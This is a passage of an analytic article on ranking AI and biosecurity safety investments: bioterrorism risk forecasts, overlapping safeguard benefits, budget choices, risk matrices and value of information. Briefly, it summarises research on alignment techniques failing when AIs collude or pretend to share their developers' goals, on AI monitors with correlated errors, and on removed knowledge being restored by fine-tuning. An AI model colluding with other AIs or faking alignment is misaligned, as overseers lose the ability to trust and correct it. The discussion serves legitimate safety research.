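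The 0.85-point reduction is also a difference between two medians, so it may not match any single expert's estimate of the reduction. A median can also greatly understate expected harm. If three experts put a risk at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 0.44%, because the highest estimate pulls up the average.

A bigger problem for a ranking is that the 0.4% applies to the protections together. The fall might come mostly from the models' safeguards, mostly from screening, or about equally from both, and a funder who can afford only one needs to know which one reduces the risk more. If, for illustration, each measure removed the same share of whatever risk remained, whichever measure came first would reduce the risk from 1.25% to about 0.71%, a fall of 0.54 points, and the other would reduce it by a further 0.31 points. Dividing the total fall of 0.85 points equally would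 then undervalue the first measure.

The protection for AI models was a package of measures, including a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary so that nobody could download one and remove its safeguards. Society could lose much more from that requirement than from a chatbot filter, since Bengio and colleagues describe substantial research benefits from downloadable models. Mandatory screening was hypothetical too. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a review of US policy, US screening was largely voluntary for decades but has recently gained political support.

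### The same change in risk, very different harm

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built a model of a narrower danger, that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people in several groups by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught, the share who would try, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. In a scenario where AI substantially helps with both laboratory work and planning, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

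That is also a change of 0.85 percentage points, but Righetti values it at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. The value of a statistical life explains none of the gap, because the model uses $8.75 million, which is less than the $10 million above. The difference comes from severity. Dividing 12,000 deaths by 0.85% gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times the minimum in the forecasting question:

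| Deaths if an epidemic happens | Expected deaths a year from 0.85 points of risk | Value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the minimum in the forecasting question) | 850 | $8.5 billion |
| 300,000 (the historical average) | 2,550 | $25.5 billion |
| 1.4 million (implied by Righetti's totals) | about 12,000 | about $120 billion |

A funder who used the first row for one safeguard and the last row for another could rank the two in the wrong order, even if no one disagreed about their effects. The 12,000 deaths are also the harm that AI would add before anyone responds, so a safeguard would avoid all of them only if it cancelled the entire increase.

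These figures are very uncertain. The model's 90% range is 0.15% to 13% for the annual probability with AI and 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the increase was about 6,000 deaths, half of Righetti's. Their ranges were wider for the chance of an epidemic than for the number of capable people, and wider still for deaths. The summary on GovAI's page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, which it equates to about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

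The model is not independent confirmation of the forecasting study. Righetti was an author of both, used the survey's forecasts to inform several of the model's inputs, and recruited the five forecasters who reviewed the model from the survey's participants. They had read the model's reasoning before answering, which may have drawn their estimates towards the model's.

The model is more useful for showing where better evidence is needed. Righetti considers the number of potential attackers and the severity of epidemics the best-supported inputs, and the share of people who would attempt an attack one of the weakest. That share matters because AI could make an attack easier and more tempting. If AI raised laboratory success among science graduates to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. They would exceed 100,000 if one in a million of those graduates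 also attempted an attack each year. An uplift trial can provide evidence about ability, but not about how many people would want to attack.

### How well did the forecasters do?

Before Active Site's results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% would with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

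The generalists came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 30% and 40%. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill carries over to technical subjects, because the groups were small. Estimating a safeguard's effect also requires estimating how much difference AI makes, and the generalists have less of an advantage there. Their median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, and the virologists' imply an increase of a third, but the trial did not detect an effect.

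After seeing the results, 65 people again estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A measure that removes a fixed share of this risk would therefore be worth a third less. This change is small compared with the fourteenfold difference that severity makes.

The forecasters also said how the results of future trials would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to uplift would greatly overvalue the safeguard.

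Forecasters, by contrast, underestimated AI's performance on written tests. In the 2025 survey, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. According to TIME, the survey had closed that February. Because forecasters underestimated AI's test performance but overestimated what novices could do with AI, scaling all their forecasts up or down would not correct the errors.

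### A survey of 24 risks

A ranking of AI safety investments has to cover risks other than epidemics. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from false information to dangerous AI capabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. SaferAI also uses this method for its estimates.

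The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They expected "pragmatic mitigations" to make the harms less severe. With those in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, but the experts still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance.

The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. For example, a weapon designed with AI could count both as a weapons risk and as a dangerous capability. If each risk had a 5% chance, treating them as independent would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe, even with the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of what the experts believe, and do not present them as calibrated frequencies.

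Another difficulty is that two risks with the same chance of catastrophe could differ a hundredfold in expected harm. A catastrophe is defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

Average severity scores, which run from 1 to 5, are also hard to convert into expected losses, because one step on the scale can represent a hundredfold increase in losses. A risk equally likely to cost $10 million or $200 billion could have the same average score as one certain to cost $1 billion, although the first risk's expected loss is about 100 times greater. The survey is good evidence that many experts expect serious risks to remain despite ordinary precautions, but a funder could not use it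 to calculate a cost-effectiveness ratio because it does not separate the effects of individual mitigations.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

A forecast of how likely an epidemic would be if governments required screening may reflect more than the effect of screening. A forecaster who imagines mandatory screening may also imagine more careful governments, which would make an epidemic less likely for other reasons.

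The effect can be large. Suppose that screening does nothing at all, and that half of the possible futures have careful governments and half have careless ones. Careful governments face a 0.2% annual risk and require screening 80% of the time. Careless ones face a 1% risk and require it 20% of the time. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

With screening: 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.36%  
Without screening: 0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.84%

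Screening appears to cut the risk by more than half, even though it has no effect. The bias can also lead forecasters to underestimate the benefits of screening. If governments usually introduced it after an attack, forecasters might associate it with a more dangerous world. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking forecasters to hold everything else fixed, but they can't be sure that forecasters do.

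Forecasts about AI capabilities have the same weakness. The median expert in the 2025 survey said that the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. An expert who didn't expect this until the 2030s might reasonably have taken an early success as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in many other areas. AI did succeed early, but a new panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 still gave a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028. This is not a clean test, because the panels and questions differed and developers had strengthened some safeguards in the meantime, but it is a reason to doubt that the jump to 1.5% measured the effect of that capability alone.

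### When attackers adapt

Attackers who meet a better safeguard can try more often or switch to another model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones. In the misuse example, if half of the attackers whom the improved safeguards stop could switch to an equally useful downloadable model, the improvement would avoid $250 million a year instead of $500 million. The developer's own tests would not detect this difference.

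Some protections are also easier to undo than others. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from downloadable models after training, but researchers have reversed this by training the models on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the knowledge out of the original training data seems harder to undo, although Bengio and colleagues note that developers can't be sure they have found all of it in such large datasets.

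A ranking should therefore compare how long measures last as well as how well they work at first. If attackers halved the benefit of the improved safeguards every year, the improvement would avoid $500 million in its first year but only about $970 million over five years. A measure that avoided a steady $300 million a year would avoid $1.5 billion over the same period. At the same total cost, it would be the better investment, even though the safeguards would do better in a first-year test.

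## How are several investments ranked against each other?

The obvious way to rank several safety investments is to work out the cost-effectiveness ratio of each and start with the highest. This can go badly wrong, because buying one measure changes what the others are worth. In the misuse example, where all the numbers are invented, the event tree puts expected harm at $1 billion a year. Each of the four measures improves a different part of the tree:

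| Measure | What it changes | Cost a year | Harm avoided, taken alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Harm from a successful attack falls from $20 billion to $15 billion | $20 million | $250 million | 12.5 |
| Safeguards | Failure rate falls from 20% to 10% | $50 million | $500 million | 10 |
| Screening | Failure rate falls from 50% to 20% | $100 million | $600 million | 6 |
| Monitoring | Attempts fall from 10 to 8 a year | $40 million | $200 million | 5 |

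Screening avoids the most harm, but it comes third because it costs the most.

### Why the benefits do not add up

The four benefits sum to $1,550 million a year, which is more than all the harm there is to avoid. The sum counts some harm more than once. If the safeguards stop an attack, screening cannot stop it again, and a better response has no damage to limit. To find the combined effect, multiply together the shares of harm that the measures leave behind:

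Remaining harm: $1,000 million × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = $120 million a year  
Harm avoided: $1,000 million − $120 million = $880 million a year

Together, the four measures cost $210 million, so their combined return is about 4.2 to 1, which is lower than the return of any one measure alone.

A funder who recalculates after each purchase can see the returns falling:

| Next purchase | Further harm avoided | Ratio at that point | Harm remaining |
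|---|---|---|---|
| Response | $250 million | 12.5 | $750 million |
| Safeguards | $375 million | 7.5 | $375 million |
| Screening | $225 million | 2.25 | $150 million |
| Monitoring | $30 million | 0.75 | $120 million |

Monitoring returns 5 to 1 alone but only 0.75 to 1 after the other three. It still prevents a fifth of attempts, but each attempt now does much less harm on average. A funder who counts harm to everyone should stop after screening, having spent $170 million, and accept a residual risk of $150 million a year. (A company that bears only part of the harm might stop sooner.)

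Two people could therefore agree on every number in the tree and still disagree about whether monitoring is worth the money, because one assumes it is bought first and the other assumes it is bought last. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), Baum and Barrett, who also drew the fault tree for superintelligence, recommend assessing "suites of actions" together to avoid this problem.

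### Choosing within a fixed budget

Suppose the funder has only $150 million a year. Starting with the best ratios, it buys response and safeguards for $70 million. The remaining $80 million is not enough for screening, so it buys monitoring instead. The three measures cost $110 million and avoid $700 million of harm. But safeguards and screening together cost $150 million and avoid $800 million, so they are the better choice, even though this leaves out response, which has the highest ratio.

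Baum and Barrett point out that choosing measures on a fixed budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller must pick the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. A small item with a high value for its size may still be the wrong one to pack if it leaves no room for something bigger. In the misuse example, the best set changes with the budget:

| Budget | Best set of measures | Harm avoided |
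|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Response and safeguards | $625 million |
| $150 million | Safeguards and screening | $800 million |
| $170 million | Response, safeguards and screening | $850 million |
| $210 million | All four | $880 million |

Response belongs in the best set at a budget of $100 million, drops out at $150 million and returns at $170 million, so no fixed list of priorities could give the best set at every budget. The table also shows that another $20 million would avoid a further $50 million of harm, which gives the funder a reason to ask for it.

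Four measures can form 16 combinations, counting the choice to buy nothing, so a person can check them all by hand. Twenty measures can form more than a million, which a computer can still check easily. Estimating what each combination would do is harder.

### When the simple rule is safe

Funding the measures that avoid the most harm per dollar first gives the best result if three conditions hold: the benefit of each measure doesn't depend on which others are funded, funders can buy any fraction of a measure, and each further dollar spent on a measure avoids no more harm than the last.

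The budget problem above comes from the second condition. Suppose the four measures protected against four separate risks of $1 billion each, so that their benefits did add up. With $150 million, the simple rule would still choose response, safeguards and monitoring, which would avoid $950 million, even though safeguards and screening would avoid $1,100 million. But if the funder could spend its last $80 million on four-fifths of the screening programme, it would avoid $1,230 million, and no other use of the money would do better.

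Working down a list ranked by cost-effectiveness causes only a small error when each measure takes up a small part of the budget. This approach is safe for a foundation that makes hundreds of small grants for unrelated problems, but not for an AI company choosing between a few expensive protections against the same attackers.

Recalculating the ratios after each purchase helps with overlap, but it does not always find the best set. For example, suppose one measure costs $100 million and would remove 90% of a $1 billion risk, while ten others cost $10 million each and would each remove 10% of whatever risk remained. The large measure has a ratio of 9. Each small one starts at 10, and the next small measure still has the higher ratio after every purchase. A funder with $100 million who follows the ratios would therefore buy all ten small measures and avoid $651 million, when the large one would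 have avoided $900 million.

Some measures are also worth more together. An alarm that detects attacks is useless without an overnight team that has the authority to respond, and the team can do little without the alarm. Suppose each costs $30 million and avoids no losses alone, but together they avoid $300 million in losses. Each has a ratio of zero on its own, so a funder who ranked them separately would buy neither.

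A single measure can also affect several risks. Baum and Barrett give the example of spare capacity in supply chains, which would help people recover from many kinds of disaster. The more risks a measure reduces, the less its value depends on knowing exactly how large each one is. Accurate estimates matter much more when a measure reduces one risk but increases another, because a measure that seems to reduce total risk may increase it if the estimates are wrong.

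### Measures that share a weakness

The $880 million figure assumes that the four measures share no weakness that would make them fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that everyone recommends layers of defence but "nobody says what a layer is worth". One reason is that a layer's value depends on which layers are already in place.

The less reliable of two safeguards can be the better purchase if the more reliable one shares a weakness with a safeguard already in place. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time and can afford one more. The first candidate also fails 10% of the time, but because it works in a similar way, it fails in half the cases that get past the existing safeguard. The second fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing one. Both safeguards would fail together 5% of the time if the company added the first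 candidate, and 3% of the time if it added the second.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment research. They examined which of seven conditions, such as AIs colluding or pretending to share their developers' goals, could make each of seven techniques fail. Three techniques that are cheap to add to current training methods share nearly all their weaknesses. One of these, training on human ratings of a model's answers, is already standard.

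Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, AIs argue opposing sides in front of a judge, and in representation engineering, researchers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that the two together would cover almost all of the seven conditions. They conclude that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

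The principle is sound, but the analysis is too rough to support a ranking. Dung and Mai call their work exploratory. They marked each technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear based on argument, without measured failure rates. Nobody has shown that debate works in practice on the most advanced models. There is also reason to expect shared weaknesses to grow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and defend software, cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so a second AI monitor may add less protection than it would have with older models.

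Uncertainty about which measures will work creates the same difficulty. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that funding measures in order of rank does not get the most from a budget when their effects are uncertain but correlated. Suppose two research projects each have a 50% chance of success but rely on the same theory, so they succeed or fail together. A third relies on a different theory and has an independent 40% chance. If one success is enough to solve the problem, funding the two highest-ranked projects gives a 50% chance of solving it, while funding one of them and the third gives a 70% chance. Cox recommends choosing measures as a portfolio, as investors do when they spread their money across different kinds of companies.

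### Dividing money between two measures

So far the funder has bought each measure whole or not at all. Many real budgets are easier to divide, since a company can hire a few more testers or a few more reviewers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) derives a condition for dividing money between two such uses.

They write the expected loss from an automated system as the product of three numbers: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm, S. Spending x dollars on testing reduces the first probability, f(x). Spending y dollars on oversight, such as human approval or a shutdown switch, reduces the second, g(y). The total budget is B, so the problem is:

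Minimise S × f(x) × g(y), subject to x + y = B

One more dollar on testing avoids S × g(y) × |f′(x)| of harm, where f′(x) is the rate at which the failure probability changes as spending rises. One more dollar on oversight avoids S × f(x) × |g′(y)|. If the first amount is larger, moving a dollar from oversight to testing reduces the expected loss. The funder can keep improving the split until the two are equal:

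S × g(y) × |f′(x)| = S × f(x) × |g′(y)|

The formal proof adds λ(x + y − B) to the expected loss and sets the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero, which gives the same equation. The resulting λ is the harm that one more dollar of budget would avoid.

To apply this to the misuse example, suppose the funder can spend any amount on safeguards and screening, with diminishing returns. If x and y are in millions of dollars, the failure rates could be:

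Safeguards: 0.2 ÷ (1 + x/50)  
Screening: 0.5 ÷ (1 + 3y/200)

These formulas give the original rates of 10% after $50 million for safeguards and 20% after $100 million for screening. At that split, another dollar would avoid $2.00 of harm if spent on safeguards but only $1.20 if spent on screening, so the funder should move money towards safeguards. The two returns are equal, at about $1.41, when $83 million goes to safeguards and $67 million to screening. Moving this $33 million raises the harm avoided only from $800 million to $812.5 million, which suggests that a funder need not find the exact split.

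If investments can be partly funded, response also returns to the best set. A funder that spends $20 million on response and splits the other $130 million in the best way avoids about $836 million.

But equal returns are not always possible. Suppose instead that every $50 million halved the safeguards' failure rate again, and every $100 million cut screening's failure rate by a further 60%. Both have diminishing returns, but safeguards would always return more per dollar than screening. The funder should put all $150 million into safeguards, which would avoid $875 million. Srivastava and Sah's proof finds where the two returns are equal, but it does not establish that a split with equal returns exists or that it is the best one.

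*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a more extreme result for a defender who divides a budget between detecting and preventing attacks. In this model, detection pushes attackers towards targets where the damage is irreversible. Once attackers are capable enough, any spending on detection increases total risk, so the whole budget should go to prevention.

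The equal-returns condition also supports oversight less than Srivastava and Sah suggest. They conclude that money should shift from improving the model to overseeing it when failures are very likely to cause harm. But in their equation, the return on preventing failures is proportional to the probability that a failure causes harm, so a high probability makes testing more valuable, unless oversight spending is also especially effective in such cases. That may often be true, since the first few checks on an unsupervised system could catch a lot, but it is an extra assumption.

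### What one large loss can show

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their method with Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, an error in newly installed software caused Knight's system to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. They put the loss at $440 million, the most the firm could have lost at about $500 million, and the probability that a failure would cause harm at 0.9. They then work backwards:

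$440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million, so P(failure) ≈ 0.98

They estimate from this that better oversight would have reduced the probability of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15 and the expected loss to $74 million. They estimate that better testing would have reduced the probability of failure from 0.98 to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million.

The 0.98 is not a sound estimate. The equation describes an average over many software releases, but the $440 million loss came from just one. The same loss could have occurred even if only 1% of releases failed. A 98% failure rate would mean that almost every release put the firm at risk of bankruptcy.

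The official account also makes the failure look much less inevitable. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. A mistake with test data in October 2011 had already cost the firm about $7.5 million. The SEC puts the 2012 loss at over $460 million and says a simple double-check could have averted it.

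Whether the better oversight is worth buying depends on the failure rate. At a 98% failure rate, it would avoid about $367 million in losses per release, compared with $3.75 million at 1%. Srivastava and Sah suggest that oversight might cost $1 million to $5 million a year. For a firm with one such release a year, paying $5 million would be well worth it at a 98% failure rate but would lose money at 1%.

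Even if the 0.98 were right, the case would not show that oversight should get more money than testing. Testing leaves the smaller expected loss, and Srivastava and Sah give no cost for it. The two improvements also overlap, like the measures in the misuse example. On its own, oversight avoids $367 million and testing avoids $396 million, which add up to far more than the original loss. Once testing is in place, oversight avoids only another $37.5 million.

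Their method is better suited to a case they invented, where a bank uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month and makes an error in 3% of them. That is 30 errors a month, enough for a real bank to measure the failure rate from its own records. Human review costs $100,000 a month and reduces the share of errors that cause harm from 85% to 15%. If each harmful error costs $50,000, review avoids $1.05 million in losses a month.

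### When the risks are large enough to make everyone poorer

The measures in the misuse example interact because they protect against the same attacks. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that projects against unrelated catastrophes also interact if they are large enough. Two projects can each be worth their cost on their own even if society should fund only one.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, and each would halve whatever people then had to consume. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. To avert one, people would be willing to give up 40%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. If consumption starts at 1, the choices are:

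| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Welfare here is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better. Under this formula, losing a given amount hurts more when people have less. Paying for the first project makes people poorer today, so giving up another 35% hurts more. They also have less to fear, because one catastrophe will no longer happen. Averting one catastrophe is therefore the best option, though averting both would still be better than averting neither.

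Starting with the best project does not solve the problem either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. Averting the first costs a third of consumption, and people would give up half to be rid of it. Averting either of the others costs a fifth, and people would give up three-eighths. Martin and Pindyck convert these figures into units of welfare, in which the benefits add up but the costs multiply:

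Score = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost)

The first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and the other two each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, which scores 1.33. Also averting one of the others raises the score to 1.39, and averting all three gives 1.37. But the best choice is to avert only the second and third, which scores 1.41.

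Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real dangers, using rough estimates of their frequency, severity and cost. With moderate aversion to risk, society should avert all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, averting each of the seven would pass a cost-benefit test if considered alone. Martin and Pindyck present the numbers as largely illustrative, and they should not be taken as advice about the climate.

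The result depends on some modelling choices. If people are less averse to risk, so that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the ordinary test still works. It also works if both costs and benefits change how fast the economy grows instead of how much people consume at each moment, although Martin and Pindyck find that less realistic. Applying their method properly would also mean listing every major catastrophe, which the American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) says might be prohibitively difficult.

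For most decisions about AI safety, the effect is too small to matter, because a $50 million safeguard does not make a country noticeably poorer. It could matter for a policy such as halting AI development for years, or for many smaller projects taken together. Martin and Pindyck consider many identical small dangers. Averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption, and people would pay 2% to avert it. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, but society should fund only 17 of them, or 6 if it is much more averse to risk.

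### What scores and risk matrices lose

Many organisations avoid these calculations by scoring risks in a table known as a risk matrix. Staff rate how often each risk might happen and how bad it would be, and the two ratings together determine its priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a mathematical analysis of these tables, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

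A small invented matrix shows why. Each risk gets a score from 1 to 3 for frequency and for severity, and the priority is the product of the two:

| Score | Average number of events a year | Harm from each event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 0.01 | Less than $1 billion |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| 3 | More than 0.1 | More than $10 billion |

Two risks that both score 2 for frequency and 2 for severity on a risk matrix could have expected harms of $10 million and $1 billion a year. The matrix ranks them equally, although one is a hundred times larger.

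A risk matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. An event that happens 0.02 times a year and does $2 billion of harm has an expected harm of $40 million a year and a priority of 4. An event that happens 0.009 times a year and does $200 billion of harm has an expected harm of $1.8 billion a year but a lower priority of 3. Cox found that when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks fit this pattern, since fraud happens every day and the worst catastrophes have never happened.

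Even the direction of the scale can change the ranking. A review summarized by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) found two competing conventions in the petroleum industry and showed that rankings could reverse between them. In the matrix above, 3 is the worst score and the highest product comes first. If 1 were the worst score and the lowest product came first, the rare $200 billion event would have a product of 3 and the $2 billion event a product of 4, so the two risks would swap places even though the facts were the same.

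For a funder, the most serious defect of a matrix is that it rates risks, while the funder has to choose between measures. The misuse example starts with 0.05 successful attacks a year at $20 billion each, which gives a priority score of 2 × 3 = 6. None of the four measures would change that score on its own. Response, safeguards and screening together wouldn't change it either, because they leave attacks at 0.01 a year, just inside the middle band. Adding monitoring lowers the frequency to 0.008 and halves the score to 3. A manager who relied on the matrix would see no benefit from spending $170 million on the first three measures to avoid $850 million of harm, but a large benefit from spending another $40 million on monitoring to avoid $30 million more.

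Someone who puts a risk in the middle band of a risk matrix has already made a rough numerical estimate, and recording only the band discards part of that estimate. This weakens the usual defence of risk matrices, which is that they are quick and that nobody has precise numbers. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends combining simple quantitative models with managers' judgement. For AI safety, that could be as simple as writing down a range for the frequency, a range for the harm, and what each measure would change and cost.

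## How should a ranking treat very uncertain numbers?

A ranking based on single best guesses doesn't show how easily its order could change. Analysts can instead give each uncertain number a range, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and count how often each investment comes first. The same results show whether it is worth paying to learn more before choosing.

### Carrying ranges through a model

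The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which SaferAI uses in its cyber models. To rank investments, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates every option's benefit from those values, and records which option did best. After thousands of these runs, an analyst knows each option's average benefit and how often it came first.

That share can show that one option is clearly better even when the ranges alone make the two look about equal. In the invented misuse example, suppose a funder can buy either safeguards for $50 million a year or screening for $100 million, but not both. Safeguards avoid 50% of expected harm and screening avoids 60%. The chance that attackers complete the remaining steps is again between 1% and 25%, with every value assumed equally likely, which puts expected harm between $200 million and $5 billion a year. After costs, safeguards are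 worth between $50 million and $2.45 billion a year, and screening between $20 million and $2.9 billion.

Those ranges overlap almost completely, yet screening ranks first in 94% of runs. This is because both measures are used against the same attackers, and screening does better whenever expected harm is above $500 million. A simulation shows this only if it uses the same random draw for both options in each run. It must also account for correlations between inputs, such as an AI's skill at different steps of the same attack.

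The ranking also depends on how probability is spread across the range. Suppose the chance follows a log-uniform distribution from 1% to 25%, so it is as likely to fall between 1% and 5% as between 5% and 25%. Screening then ranks first in only 72% of runs. Experts who give a range rarely say how likely they think the different values within it are.

With this second shape, the median expected harm is $1 billion a year but the average is $1.5 billion. A funder who wants to avoid as much harm as possible should use the average, because the more dangerous half of the runs contains 83% of the harm. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest, that averages are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, which is a fair warning to anyone describing the most likely state of the world.

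Counting how often each option comes first is not enough either. An option could win by $1 million in 90% of runs and lose by $1 billion in the rest. The funder needs to know how often a choice would be wrong and how large the loss would be.

### Averaging a ratio

When costs are uncertain, averaging the possible cost-effectiveness ratios can give a different ranking from dividing the harm avoided by the average cost. Suppose a measure avoids $300 million of harm and is equally likely to cost $20 million or $100 million. Its ratio is either 15 or 3, which averages 9. But its average cost is $60 million, and $300 million divided by $60 million is 5. Screening, with a ratio of 6, ranks below this measure by the first method and above it by the second.

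The right calculation depends on what the funder commits to. If it will finish the project whatever the cost, the answer is 5, because two such projects, one cheap and one expensive, would avoid $600 million in harm for $120 million. If it will instead spend a fixed $60 million, the answer is 9, because that would pay for three projects at the low cost or three-fifths of one at the high cost. Few safeguards are useful when only three-fifths complete, so it is usually safer to divide the average benefit by the average cost, which gives 5.

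### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the funder learned an uncertain number first. Return to the choice between safeguards and screening, with expected harm fixed at $1 billion a year. Screening still avoids $600 million, but safeguards are now equally likely to cut the risk by 90% or by 10%:

| Choice | Net benefit if safeguards cut risk by 90% | Net benefit if safeguards cut risk by 10% | Average |
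|---|---|---|---|
| Buy safeguards | $850 million | $50 million | $450 million |
| Buy screening | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Learn first, then buy the better one | $850 million | $500 million | $675 million |

Without more information, the funder should buy screening. Learning first raises the average from $500 million to $675 million, so the information is worth up to $175 million. The gain comes from avoiding the $350 million loss the funder takes when screening is the wrong choice, which happens half the time.

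Real tests are less reliable. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time would be worth $95 million here. One that is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because safeguards would still look worse than screening even after a good result. Delay can also cancel out the value of testing. The funder loses about $42 million in benefits for every month with neither measure in place, so it should run screening while it tests the safeguards, if it can switch later.

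Research can settle some questions much better than others. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts this with the risk of nuclear war, which depends largely on events that have not happened yet.

### Barrett's version without a price on lives

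The calculation above puts harm in dollars. That is hard to do for a global catastrophe, since published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposed a formula that needs only probabilities and costs (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk):

Value of information = E[c_s^b × (p_0^a − p_s^a) ÷ (p_0^b − p_s^b) − c_s^a]

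- E[ ] is the average over all the runs of a simulation.
- p is the probability of a global catastrophe in a year, and c is the cost of an option.
- The subscript 0 means doing nothing new, and s means the option with the best cost-effectiveness ratio.
- The superscript b means before the research, and a means after it.

So p_0 − p_s is the fall in probability that the chosen option causes, and the research may change which option is chosen. In any run where the choice stays the same, the expression is zero. Suppose the choice changes in one run, and the new option costs $100 million and has three times the ratio of the old one. The old option would need $300 million to achieve the same fall in probability, so the information was worth $200 million in that run.

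Barrett illustrated the formula with two protections. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, while a year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion. Redirection would help only against visible asteroids. The food would also help after a strike by a dark comet or a nuclear war. Barrett assumed that each protection would cut the relevant risks by somewhere between 10% and 90%, and ran the model 10,000 times:

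| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that food stockpiling ranks first | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Chance that asteroid redirection ranks first | 0.2 | 0.999 |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Leaving out one risk reverses the ranking, for the same reason that incomplete event trees undervalue broad protections. Barrett presents the numbers as a simplified illustration, and the $400 million looks especially fragile because, if the formula is applied run by run, all of it comes from the roughly 10 runs in 10,000 where the $1.8 trillion stockpile came out best.

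Barrett's derivation also has a flaw. It starts from the sensible condition that research is worth paying for until its cost brings the average ratio back down to what it was without research. It then replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, on the grounds that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated. A lack of correlation doesn't justify this step, because division is not linear.

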